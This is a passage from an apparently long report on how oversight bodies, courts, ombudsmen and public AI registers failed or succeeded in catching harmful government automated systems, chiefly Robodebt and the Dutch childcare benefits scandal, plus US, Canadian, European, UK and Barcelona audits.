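People could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, where many members questioned the legal basis for averaging. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, counts 431 first-level decisions from 2016 to 2022 that did so, and about 114 that accepted averaging in the circumstances of the case. Four in five of these decisions went against the department's method, but there was only about one such adverse decision for every 880 people who later received a refund.

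Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that averaging alone could not prove a debt. He had invited the department to the hearing and asked it to answer legal questions in writing. The department did not attend and left two of the questions unanswered. Its lawyers then found no grounds to challenge the ruling, but the department kept averaging other people's earnings.

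The department could do this because a first-level decision bound it only in the case before the tribunal. The hearings were private and the tribunal did not publish its decisions, so the next person in the same position couldn't cite Carney's ruling. The department had a duty to tell the tribunal about the ruling in later cases, but failed to. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the senior official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted to never reading a 2017 ruling that the debts were not legally enforceable.

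If the department had appealed, the case would have gone to a level of the tribunal that usually published its decisions. An internal recommendation in May 2018, quoted by Kyrou, was not to appeal because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Accepting each defeat allowed the department to keep using averaging. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Learning from merits review* quotes the Federal Court's 2021 remark that much hardship could have been avoided if the government had either followed the tribunal's decisions or appealed against them.

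The Administrative Review Council, whose job was to monitor this whole area of law, might have connected the cases, but it lost its funding in the 2015–16 budget, which also introduced Robodebt. Kyrou thinks the council would probably have made strong public recommendations to end the scheme.

### The Ombudsman's 2017 report

From November 2016 to March 2017, the Ombudsman's office received 331 complaints about debts from the online system, according to an answer given to the Parliament of Australia. That is very few compared with the 99,404 people who had averaged debts, but complaints led the office to start an investigation in January 2017.

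The investigators asked whether the scheme was lawful and what advice Social Services had given about it. Social Services first sent them a new opinion in which one of its own lawyers, citing no legislation or case law, wrote that averaging was open to the department "as a last resort". When the investigators pressed for earlier advice, senior officials also handed over the 2014 opinion. They said Human Services had since changed the process by letting people correct the tax office's figures, but that opportunity had been in the proposal from the beginning.

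Acting Ombudsman Richard Glenn reported on Robodebt in *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (2017). He made eight recommendations for a clearer and fairer process at Centrelink, the government's benefits service, and the department accepted them all. On the main question, he concluded that the system's rules reflected the law and that it raised accurate debts from the information available. Ministers and officials cited the report for more than two years whenever anyone questioned the scheme. The Royal Commission found that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", as quoted in The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*.

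Officials deceived the Ombudsman's office, but the office also had enough information to say that the scheme's legality was in doubt. Louise Macleod, a former senior assistant ombudsman, saw several documents for the first time at the Royal Commission, including emails from 2014 about the legal problem. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), she said that with this advice the office would have publicly called for the government to scrap the scheme. But the investigators did have the 2014 legal opinion before they reported, along with an explanation of it that made little sense. The Royal Commission thought Glenn should have sought or recommended outside legal advice.

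The Ombudsman's office raised the question of legality again in 2018, but Human Services persuaded it to leave this out of its next report. That report, which the Commonwealth Ombudsman (2019) announced in April, welcomed "significant progress" on the eight recommendations. Seven months later, the government stopped relying on income averaging alone.

A weak review can do more harm than no review, because an agency can use it to answer its critics. The same could happen with a weak review before deployment.

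### The test cases that ended the scheme

In August 2018 the law firm Clayton Utz told Social Services in a draft opinion that the law did not permit the department to work out someone's benefit by averaging. The department did not have the draft finalised or act on it.

It took two people with legal help to force a decision. Madeleine Masterton applied for judicial review in the Federal Court in early 2019. The government's own lawyers advised that averaging couldn't prove her debt. Human Services could have defended the method in court, but instead it recalculated the debt to zero and hoped the case would end. Test cases are generally vulnerable to this, because an agency that expects to lose can give the claimant what she wants and keep the system.

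But Masterton's case had led the department to seek an opinion from the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser. In September 2019 he advised that averaged tax data could not prove a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. The second claimant, Deanna Amato, obtained a settlement that included a formal court declaration to the same effect. On 19 November 2019, shortly before that settlement became final, the minister announced that the department would stop raising debts solely from averaged income. This was almost five years after the first legal warning and 15 months after Clayton Utz's draft.

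### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

Dutch childcare benefit goes to working parents, who pay part of the cost of childcare themselves. In the years of the scandal, the Tax Administration's benefits department paid it in advance, based on parents' estimates, and calculated the final amount after the year had ended. If parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share, the department took back the entire year's benefit.

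Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the benefit covers €10,000, and the family should pay the other €2,000 but has receipts for only €1,500. A proportionate rule would recognise €11,500 of the costs and reclaim €417, but the rule the department applied would reclaim all €10,000.

The department read this rule into legislation that didn't clearly require it, and the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, agreed. Officials could also label parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence. Parents with this label lost the ordinary right to repay in affordable instalments, and some lost their homes or jobs.

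Political pressure made enforcement harsher. In 2013 Dutch television revealed that a gang had brought people from Bulgaria to claim benefits at addresses where they did not live. Members of parliament demanded a tougher line, and the Tax Administration formed a team to pursue childcare agencies and other intermediaries it suspected of organising fraud. In 2014 the Tax Administration stopped payments to families who used one agency in Eindhoven, without first establishing that each family had done something wrong.

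### What the risk model added

From 2013 the benefits department also used a risk-classification model, software trained on past applications to score how likely an application was to contain mistakes. Officials examined the applications with the highest scores. *Xenophobic Machines*, a 2021 report by Amnesty International, says these officials received no information about why a family's application had scored highly.

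Until October 2018, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in July 2020 that this was unlawful and discriminatory, since the department did not need nationality to judge the risk of a mistake. The authority also objected that, apart from the model, officials had used applicants' nationality to search for organised fraud and the department had kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationality long after it should have deleted it. The department still held such data on about 1.4 million people in May 2018.

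The algorithm was only one part of the Dutch scandal, though many retellings blame it for the whole. The model selected whom to check, but it did not set the debts, and the Eindhoven families came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. Parents with a missing receipt would have faced the all-or-nothing rule even without the model. Under a proportionate rule, a biased model would still have sent more foreign parents for checks, but the debts would have been smaller. In the invented example, a missing €500 would have cost the family €417 under a proportionate rule, and the all-or-nothing rule cost them 24 times as much.

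### What parents, courts and regulators did

Parents objected and appealed for years. The department often told them their evidence was incomplete without saying what was missing. Some of the Eindhoven families had a lawyer, Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the agency. Because she represented many of them, she could see a pattern in their letters that a parent with only one file could not.

The national ombudsman reported on their case in August 2017. He found that the department had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families, and recommended that it apologise and compensate them. His conclusion was much firmer than his Australian counterpart's four months earlier, but he too could only make recommendations. The families waited until late 2019 for compensation. The report also covered very little of the harm. The government has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

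One of the department's own lawyers, Sandra Palmen, had already told it much the same in March 2017, when she wrote a memo advising that it had acted wrongly towards the Eindhoven parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and parliament saw the memo only in October 2020. In December 2024 Palmen became the junior minister responsible for compensating the victims.

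The courts did not help parents for most of this time. The Council of State kept approving full repayment until 23 October 2019, and lower courts mostly followed its rulings. On that date, it held that the law allowed a proportionate amount after all. In 2021 the Council published a review of its own conduct, acknowledged that it had kept to its strict reading of the law for too long, and apologised.

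Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten, and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws did most to expose the scandal. They struggled to get documents from the government, and the 2020 parliamentary committee criticised ministers for giving parliament late, incomplete or wrong information. The committee also blamed parliament for passing such a harsh law and judges for upholding it.

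| Check | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Internal legal warning | Late 2014, before launch | March 2017, after families had lost their benefits |
| Ombudsman | April 2017: criticised the process, accepted its legality | August 2017: found unfair treatment, recommended compensation |
| Tribunals and courts | Tribunal members rejected averaging from 2016, one case at a time; Federal Court declaration in November 2019 | Highest court upheld full repayment until October 2019 |
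| Data protection or information authority | Did nothing to stop the scheme, according to the Royal Commission | July 2020: found the use of nationality unlawful |
| End of the main harmful practice | November 2019 | October 2019 for the repayment rule; 2020 for the risk model |

No single institutional reform would have been enough in both countries. Australia's tribunal was usually right about the law, but officials could ignore its reasoning. The Dutch Council of State could have changed the department's conduct with one ruling, but for years it ruled in the department's favour.

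### Who knew, and who could act

In Australia, managers at Human Services knew how inaccurate income averaging was, and lawyers at Social Services knew why it was probably unlawful. Tribunal members worked out the legal problem themselves. Cabinet could have refused the scheme, but its members received a misleading paper. The Federal Court could rule against it only after someone brought a case that the department didn't end early.

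Dutch parents knew they had used and paid for childcare, and benefits officials knew how large the debts were compared with the errors behind them. The Council of State could have required a proportionate calculation, but it saw one family's file at a time and deferred to what it took to be the will of parliament. Members of parliament could have changed the law, but for years ministers told them too little about its effects.

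Several things kept knowledge of the schemes' problems from the people with the power to stop them. Agencies divided the work, so the people who ran a scheme were not responsible for its legality. Rulings and memos were confidential, so outsiders could not see them. When a minister had promised savings or a crackdown on fraud, officials also had reason to tell their superiors what those superiors wanted to hear.

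This explanation is incomplete because some people had both the knowledge and the power to act, and better information would not have helped if they did not want to use it. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), Human Services paused the online system in January 2017 to improve it, so the department's leaders were able to stop it. They restarted it after the Ombudsman's report. Senior Dutch benefits officials could also have acted on Palmen's memo.

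Australia has tried to address both problems. The government accepted 56 of the Royal Commission's 57 recommendations, at least in principle, according to Services Australia. The exception was a proposal to repeal the freedom of information exemption for cabinet documents. A new tribunal replaced the old one in October 2024. It must publish decisions that involve important conclusions of law, and it can compel an agency to attend a hearing. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. A senior panel can take a case that raises a wider issue, and tribunal members must consider the panel's ruling in later cases with similar facts.

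Kyrou, who was president of the old tribunal when he described these changes, thought they would have led the tribunal to confront Robodebt by March 2017. That is plausible, but he acknowledged that the department might still have avoided a ruling from the panel. It could presumably have cancelled the debt in any case it feared losing, as it did with Masterton's. The duty to report systemic problems is more promising because it doesn't depend on a single claimant's case continuing.

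The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also recommended a legal duty on departments to help the Ombudsman. Such a duty makes it easier to punish an official who hides a document, but investigators still need to recognise poor explanations.

### Compensation and accountability

The Australian government settled a class action in November 2020, on the day set for trial, and paid about A$112 million in 2022 on top of the refunds. The claimants' lawyers appealed against that settlement in 2024, relying on what the Royal Commission had since uncovered about what officials knew. On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further A$475 million. SBS News called this Australia's largest class action settlement in *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

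About 125,000 people stand to benefit from Robodebt compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. A Federal Court of Australia notice (2025) set out a proposal to pay them A$403.55 million and the company that funded the lawsuit A$71.25 million. If the victims' portion were divided equally, each person would receive about A$3,200. The funder took a dispute over the payout to an appeals court in August 2026, according to Caulfield's (2026) *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

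People could choose a fixed payment or an individual assessment of their losses. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, updated in October 2026, says the lawyers expect to make the fixed payments between then and March 2027, and start paying individual claims in mid-2028. Those with the most complicated losses will therefore wait more than eight years after averaging ended.

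The Dutch government was more generous to each recognised victim. In December 2020 it promised every affected parent at least €30,000, whatever their original loss, and it later cancelled many of their debts and added payments of €2,000 to €10,000 for their children. By early 2025 almost 70,000 people had applied and more than 40,000 had qualified. A flat sum spares people from proving every loss, but it attracts claims from people who lost very little. Assessing all the claims took years, and parents with the greatest losses had to wait again for extra compensation.

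Holding individuals responsible has been harder in both countries. The Royal Commission referred six people to Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, which announced in June 2024 that it would not investigate because this would add nothing in the public interest. *Report to the Inspector of National Anti-Corruption Commission* (Robertson, 2025) reviewed that decision, and an investigation began in April 2025. The head of the anti-corruption body had a conflict of interest involving one of the six, so a deputy took charge.

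The deputy's 2026 report found that two officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officers in 2015 while they were preparing the proposal for cabinet. Wilson had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The report cleared the other four of corrupt conduct, including Morrison, who had gone on to be prime minister. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because key admissions they made to investigators are not admissible in a criminal trial. Investigators may therefore have to choose between getting a full account and getting evidence that can convict someone.

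The Dutch cabinet resigned over the scandal in January 2021, but its prime minister, Mark Rutte, also led the next government. Prosecutors declined that month to open a criminal investigation into the Tax Administration. In December 2021 the data protection authority fined the agency €2.75 million for its use of nationality, but the fine only moved money from one part of the state to another.

### How far the evidence carries

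These two cases can't show how often internal warnings work, because an inquiry is unlikely to examine a bad scheme that an official's legal advice stopped before launch. They also can't show how long harmful systems typically last.

Hindsight makes early warnings look clearer than they were. The 2014 advice said averaged debts "may not be" lawful, and a busy official could have taken this as a risk to manage instead of a reason to stop. Later advice within Social Services was blunter, and Wilson agreed at the Royal Commission that it was unequivocal. Investigators with the same documents can disagree about what people intended. The Royal Commission found that another Social Services official, Catherine Halbert, had knowingly engaged in conduct that was meant to mislead the Ombudsman or had that effect. The anti-corruption body, applying its own legal definition, found that she had not engaged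 in corrupt conduct.

Neither scheme depended on advanced AI. Robodebt's income averaging was simple division, and the Dutch model only ranked applications for people to check. Confidential advice, unpublished rulings, promised savings and demands that individuals prove their innocence kept both schemes going, and could protect a more advanced system in the same way.

More complex software would be harder to challenge than Robodebt. Robodebt used the same unlawful step in every averaged debt, so one court declaration could undermine them all. A machine-learning model may be wrong about different people for different reasons, so a claimant who proves one mistake might help nobody else. Carney was able to read the department's calculation, compare it with the statute, and see that the two didn't agree. That would also be harder with more complex software.

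## Audits and public registers: what oversight bodies can see

A royal commission examines one scheme after it has failed, while auditors and regulators are responsible for checking other systems still in use. To check a system, they need to know it exists, see the agency's records and employ people who can interpret them. Someone must also have the power to make the agency change what it does.

| Body | How it learns of a system | Access to records | Technical staff | Can it order a change? |
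|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress | Inventories, requests from Congress, its own audits | Broad | Yes | No, it recommends |
| US inspector general, a watchdog within one agency | Contracts, staff, complaints | Broad within that agency | Varies | No, it recommends |
| US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's office | Agencies report to it | What agencies submit, and more on request | Some | Yes, but it also promotes the use of AI |
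| European data protection authority | Complaints, press reports, consultation by agencies | Broad for personal data | Often few | Yes, it can ban a use of personal data |
| Ombudsman | Complaints | Usually broad | Often few | No, it recommends |
| Legislative committee | Hearings, questions, press reports | Varies, and ministers may resist | Often few | Only by changing the law |
| Journalists and researchers | Public registers, leaks | Freedom of information requests | Varies | No |

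Among oversight bodies, European data protection authorities come closest to having all the powers they need, but they can't use those powers on systems they don't know about. The Dutch authority ruled against the use of nationality in childcare benefits in July 2020, almost two years after officials had removed nationality from the risk model. American auditors can usually get the documents, but they can't force an agency to act on their findings.

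Public registers are meant to solve the problem of not knowing. Amsterdam and Helsinki became the first cities to publish them in September 2020, and by 2024 researchers had counted 69 worldwide, according to Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*

### Following the US inventory across three years

OMB collects and publishes the US federal inventory. Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, compared the releases for 2023, 2024 and 2025 to see how agencies' accounts of the same systems had changed. (A palimpsest is a manuscript that someone has scraped and written over.)

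The researchers first had to work out which entries described the same system. The 2024 file had no identification numbers, the other two files used different number formats, and 704 entries in 2025 had no number. The researchers first linked entries if their numbers or titles were identical, or if one title began with the other. For the rest, software scored every pair on the similarity of their titles, descriptions and bureaus, and proposed the best matches. One researcher then checked the likely matches by hand, accepting "Taxpayer 90 (Palantir prototype)" and "Taxpayer 90" as the same system but rejecting the match between "Climate Change Assessment Tool" and "DHS Asset Assessment Tool".

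Comparing the three releases produced 1,332 matches between 2024 and 2025, and found 150 systems in all three. About 38 per cent of the 2024 entries had no match in 2025. Agencies may have stopped using those systems, or merged or renamed them beyond recognition, and an outsider often can't tell which.

The inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. Some of the growth came from new AI and some from agencies reporting AI they already had, but the totals don't separate the two. OMB also changed the form, from 10 fields to 62 and then to 36. In 2025 it dropped a question about whether the AI could act without direct human involvement, and another about whether documentation was available for review. Only 17.2 per cent of the 2024 entries had reported complete documentation. OMB also moved common commercial products to a separate file. Microsoft Copilot was named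 there by 37 of 45 agencies, but they didn't have to say what data each use involved or who checked the results.

### How a label determines what an agency must disclose

The agency labels each of its own systems, and the label determines which questions about risk and safeguards it must answer.

| Agency's label in 2025 | What it had to answer |
|---|---|
| High-impact | For a deployed system, nine questions covering testing, impact assessment, potential impacts, independent review, monitoring, operator training, a fail-safe, appeals and public consultation |
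| Presumed high-impact, but not high-impact | A written reason for rejecting the presumption |
| Not high-impact | None of these |

The 2024 form used the labels "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting", which OMB merged into "high-impact". Of the 272 matched systems with either of the old labels, 228 became high-impact in 2025. The other 44, about one in six, left the top category. Agencies moved 16 of them to the middle row of the table and had to explain why. They moved the other 28 to "not high-impact", which required no explanation, and gave none for 18 of them.

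The explanations that agencies did write were often generic. Across the whole 2025 inventory, 109 entries in the middle category gave a reason, but Das and colleagues found only 69 different texts among them. The Department of Justice used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries, and that sentence repeated the official definition. One of these entries was for LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial database. In 2024 the department had labelled it rights-impacting and left the question about an impact assessment blank. In 2025 the department described the outputs in the same words but changed the label, so it no longer had to answer the question.

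Agencies also disagree about whether the same tool is high-impact. Two parts of the Department of Justice listed PATTERN, which scores prisoners' risk of reoffending. The Office of Justice Programs called it high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

Some of the 44 changes may be right, because an agency may have been too cautious in 2024 or may have stopped relying on a tool. Agencies may also have moved as many as 143 matched systems in the other direction, from neither of the old labels to one of the top two rows. But unless the agency gives a reason specific to the system, an auditor can't tell a correction from an attempt to avoid nine questions.

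### When agencies judge their own systems

Much of the disagreement is about the phrase "principal basis" in the definition of high-impact AI. In an August 2026 memo, the federal Office of Personnel Management (OPM) told agencies that AI used to help evaluate job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (Alder, 2026). OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the supporting data and logic before adopting the AI's work, the official's review justifies the decision. Its chief information officer said the memo was for agencies that had been "overly cautious".

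Quinn Anex-Ries, an analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, welcomed the clearer instructions. But he told Alder that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can greatly affect who gets the job and still escape the safeguards.

Suppose software reads 400 applications and recommends 20, and an official studies those 20 carefully. OPM's reasoning works for the people on the shortlist, but much less well for the other 380 if nobody independently reviewed their applications. Green's evidence on automation bias also gives reason to doubt that officials' reviews are as independent as OPM assumes. Once an agency decides that a tool isn't high-impact, it no longer has to report whether it trained those officials or monitors the tool. An auditor would need to know both to judge whether the review was real.

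The inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found a similar disagreement in September 2026. The SBA had hired Palantir in January for a $300,000 pilot to detect fraud in pandemic loans. The pilot wasn't in the agency's inventory, and managers told the inspector general that it wasn't high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the inspector general disagreed. The agency had no process for identifying high-impact systems and had published its first inventory only in March, two months late. In May, the GAO had criticised the agency for not consistently following federal reporting rules. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

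Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026), in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law*, argue more broadly that the Department of Homeland Security and its immigration enforcement agency, ICE, have failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards. The department's reasons, given in its inventory entries, were that analysts could use one system's matches only as investigative leads, never as the deciding factor in enforcement, and that facial matching at airline check-in was optional for travellers. These limits are relevant, but a lead can still determine whom officers investigate.

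The department's entry for Hurricane Score, which rates people in immigration case management, changed a great deal between 2024 and 2025. An inaccurate score could lead to stricter requirements for someone. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks, included country of origin among the demographic inputs, and reported a process for contesting the result. In 2025 it listed only false positives as a risk, left out country of origin, and said the law precluded an appeal. Das and colleagues found no explanation for the changes, so readers can't tell whether the department changed the score or only its description. The department retired the system in July 2026.

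### Blank answers and undocumented checks

In the 2025 inventory, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9 per cent) of the deployed high-impact systems. The Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102. Agencies reported established training for operators of only 18.1 per cent of high-impact systems. Veterans Affairs left every answer about training blank, and the Department of Justice reported that all its training was still in progress.

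Government-wide averages can therefore mislead. The percentages imply about 227 deployed high-impact systems, including at least 94 at Veterans Affairs. If both percentages refer to the same systems, at least 30 per cent of those in other departments had established training. That is still low, but the overall figure partly reflects Veterans Affairs' failure to complete a form. After OMB's April 2026 deadline for safeguards had passed, Veterans Affairs answered most of the questions it had left blank and moved the remaining systems to categories that didn't require answers.

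An agency can also stop disclosing information it once reported. In 2024 Veterans Affairs listed race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status among the inputs to its Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2025 it left the questions about data blank. Anyone who wanted to test the score for racial bias would have to look in the 2024 file to learn that race was an input.

Even a completed field may contain little information. Homeland Security was already using a tool to screen job applicants' résumés when it wrote that it would identify the tool's potential impacts during an impact assessment. The Department of Justice answered the safeguard questions for many of its systems by stating that staff had relied on the department's AI governance practices.

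An agency that leaves an answer blank hasn't disclosed a check, but it may still have done one. The inspector general for the IRS, the US tax agency, investigated this difference in a report published in September 2026. Managers and data scientists said in interviews that the IRS had been checking the quality of the data behind its AI systems. When the inspector general examined the paperwork for five cases, one had documents describing the tests and the other four had no testing documents (Bracken, 2026, *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds*).

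The IRS staff may well have done good work on all five, but without a record of a test, an auditor can't judge it and a new employee can't repeat it after the model changes. IRS officials acknowledged that better records would probably improve their decisions about risk, and accepted the recommendation to standardise the checks.

### What registers in Canada and Europe leave out

Canada's first federal AI register, published in November 2025, lists 409 systems from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found that 86 per cent of the systems were for internal use. This may be accurate, since much government AI summarises documents or answers employees' questions. But the list also includes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data.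 Entries rarely described how agencies trained people to use a system, how officials should weigh its results, or what errors to expect. For 24.4 per cent of systems, the register didn't specify the data used.

Germany has no comprehensive national register. Peljto and colleagues turned a detailed proposal for one into checklists and applied them to two existing platforms. The more relevant one, a federal "marketplace" of AI systems called MaKI, lists government systems but lets agencies decide whether to take part. In May 2026 it listed 115 systems in use and another 205 being planned or decommissioned. The platform has fields for data protection impact assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed, with no reason given. The other platform mainly promotes research and industry. It lists 1,305 projects and publishes no risk assessments.

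Registers can also leave out the systems that people most need to know about. Peljto and colleagues cite research showing that Amsterdam and Helsinki first listed mostly uncontroversial municipal tools and omitted welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. The EU is setting up a database of high-risk AI, but its entries for policing, migration and border control will be in a section closed to the public.

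A register that defines AI narrowly can also leave out harmful systems. The AI Act excludes simple formulas, and the European Commission's guidelines also exclude basic statistical methods such as linear regression. A register using this definition would have left out Robodebt and probably Idaho's care budgets, because neither needed anything more advanced than these methods.

### The case for registers

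Supporters of registers can reply that most are only a few years old and that some have improved quickly. US agencies had to report whether they had developed or bought each system. They left about 20 per cent of these answers blank in 2024 and fewer than 3 per cent in 2025. The share of blank answers about demographic inputs fell from 57.6 to 34.5 per cent. Part of the improvement came from simpler questions with fixed options, and many of the new answers contain little detail, but they still give auditors more information to start from.

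Registration can also be useful inside an agency. Peljto and colleagues describe Dutch research which found that filling in an entry made officials consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how to manage its risks. It also found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and only 5 per cent of entries included a fundamental rights assessment.

The best argument for registers is that they make later scrutiny possible. Most systems, unlike SyRI, have no dedicated law that reveals their existence. Even a half-empty register entry gives a lawyer or journalist a name to put in a freedom of information request. Old releases of a register also preserve statements that an agency has since withdrawn, which let researchers see the changes to Hurricane Score.

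Das and colleagues recommend permanent identification numbers, a visible history of changes, and a stated reason whenever an agency relabels a system. They also want public files to distinguish an unanswered question from one that no longer applies. These changes would take little work because agencies already hold most of the information.

### A duty to give notice that nobody can enforce

Knowing that an agency uses AI doesn't by itself give anyone a way to challenge that use. In *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues examined what a resident of North Carolina could do about the state's AI systems. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI council and read 49 policy documents from 19 states, including 31 from North Carolina. They checked whether each rule was in force and whether it gave the affected person a right or only gave the agency a duty.

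| What a person might need | North Carolina's position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A list of the state's AI systems | In force: agencies must keep inventories |
| Notice that AI affected them | In force as an agency duty, but the policy disclaims any enforceable right |
| A way to raise concerns about AI | Advisory: a feedback mechanism planned for December 2026 |
| Staff to escalate problems with AI | Advisory: liaison officers planned for December 2027 |
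| An appeal against a refusal of public assistance | In force under ordinary law: county hearing, state hearing, then court |

A family refused public assistance can still appeal and see its case file. But if the agency never mentions that it used software, the family has little reason to ask about it and can't use the state's AI policy to make the agency disclose it.

Gaikwad and colleagues attribute the order of these steps partly to who has the authority to take them. The governor can order agencies to compile a list, but only the legislature can create a right to sue. Two AI bills with enforcement provisions have stalled in committee. They deal mainly with deepfakes, AI developers and professionals who use AI, so they would do little for someone challenging a benefits decision. The study shows that a government can comply fully with its own transparency rules while giving people no new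 way to challenge a decision, but it covers one state and can't show whether that state's plans will fail.

### Britain's live test on benefit claims

Members of parliament can question ministers, but what they learn depends on how they word the question. On 9 October 2026 the MP Ben Spencer asked the DWP how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristics such as sex and race. The department replied on 22 October that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", according to UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026). It gave none of the figures he had asked for. It said it was extending its reviews of Universal Credit claims at risk of being incorrect, but didn't explain how it chose those claims.

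In November the department disclosed to MPs that it was running a live test of a model that helps select Universal Credit claims for these reviews. The department says staff will make all the decisions (IBTimes UK, *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, 2026). This is consistent with the October answer, because a review checks whether a claim is accurate and isn't a fraud investigation. But a claimant selected for review may still have to produce documents and may worry about losing money. Since the test uses real claims, it counts as deployment.

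Even with complete access, an auditor might not be able to answer Spencer's question about protected characteristics. Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?* describes the department's own assessment of an anti-fraud model for Universal Credit. The model was more likely to refer claimants aged 35 and over, although human reviewers found those referrals less likely to be correct. Age was the only protected characteristic for which the department had fully measured potential discrimination. According to Amnesty International, the design of the data systems prevented tests for race or gender discrimination. The department could still test for both by asking a random sample of claimants to volunteer the missing information.

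### What five years of records revealed in Barcelona

An audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment agency, shows that reviewers can learn much more from case records than from a register entry. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026) analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates with vacancies from September 2017 to September 2022. Galdón-Clavell works for Eticas, which carried out the audit.

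When an employer sent in a vacancy, an analyst at the agency translated it into filters and keywords. TalentClue, a commercial platform, then returned matching profiles. The analyst shortlisted some of these, and the employer made the final choice.

The overall results looked fair. Women were 51.5 per cent of registered candidates and 49.8 per cent of those hired, so a woman's chance of being hired was about 93 per cent of a man's. The auditors found larger differences when they divided the shortlists by type of job. In the United States, a ratio below 0.80 in the table would commonly be treated as a warning sign of unequal treatment, but that threshold has no special status in Spanish law.

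| Type of vacancy | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary of €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Among people aged 46 to 55, 13.3 per cent of men and 10.4 per cent of women reached a shortlist. The records contained almost nobody aged 55 or over, although that age group made up 15.6 per cent of the city's workforce. The agency may have failed to reach older people or filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data.

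The audit can't show what caused these gaps. The data didn't include candidates' skills or experience, and 24 per cent of records didn't state gender. The standard tests treat each pairing as independent, but one candidate could appear in many pairings, so the results probably look more certain than they are. The reassuring hiring figures are also weak evidence, because the agency didn't systematically record what happened after it sent employers a shortlist.

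The auditors didn't have full access either. TalentClue's vendor didn't disclose its matching and ranking methods to them or to the agency. The agency also hadn't kept the analysts' search terms or a record of the profiles that the platform filtered out. The auditors therefore couldn't separate the effects of the software from those of the analysts or the pool of candidates.

A brief register entry would probably have described TalentClue as a search tool and noted that a person chose every shortlist. Under OPM's reasoning, an American agency could well have labelled it "not high-impact" and answered none of the nine questions about safeguards.

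The date of an audit also affects what it finds. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates fell from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022. Overall shortlisting rates also halved, from about 18 to 9 per cent, but the gap shrank proportionally more. Galdón-Clavell recommends continuous monitoring, a service that firms like Eticas could sell. The agency could start without buying anything by saving its analysts' search terms and filters, even if the vendor keeps its matching method secret.

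## Collections of withdrawn systems: who stopped them, and when

Auditors can expose a fault in a system, but most can't make an agency stop using it. Two groups of researchers have collected cases in which someone made an agency stop.

Redden and colleagues looked for government systems that authorities had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020 they asked experts in several countries for examples and searched news reports, government documents and websites. Of the 61 systems they found, 32 were in policing and justice and 12 in welfare. They studied 12 cases in more depth and interviewed 23 people.

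Authorities had stopped 31 of the systems after full implementation, nine after a pilot or test, and three during development. The other 18 cases were advance bans or moratoriums, many of them on facial recognition. Some of these may not have preceded use, because police in those places could already have been trying commercial products such as Clearview AI. Excluding the bans, 31 of 43 systems (72 per cent) ended only after full implementation. Some of the nine pilots had also used real cases.

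| Factor in the decision to stop | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
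| Company withdrew the product | 3 |

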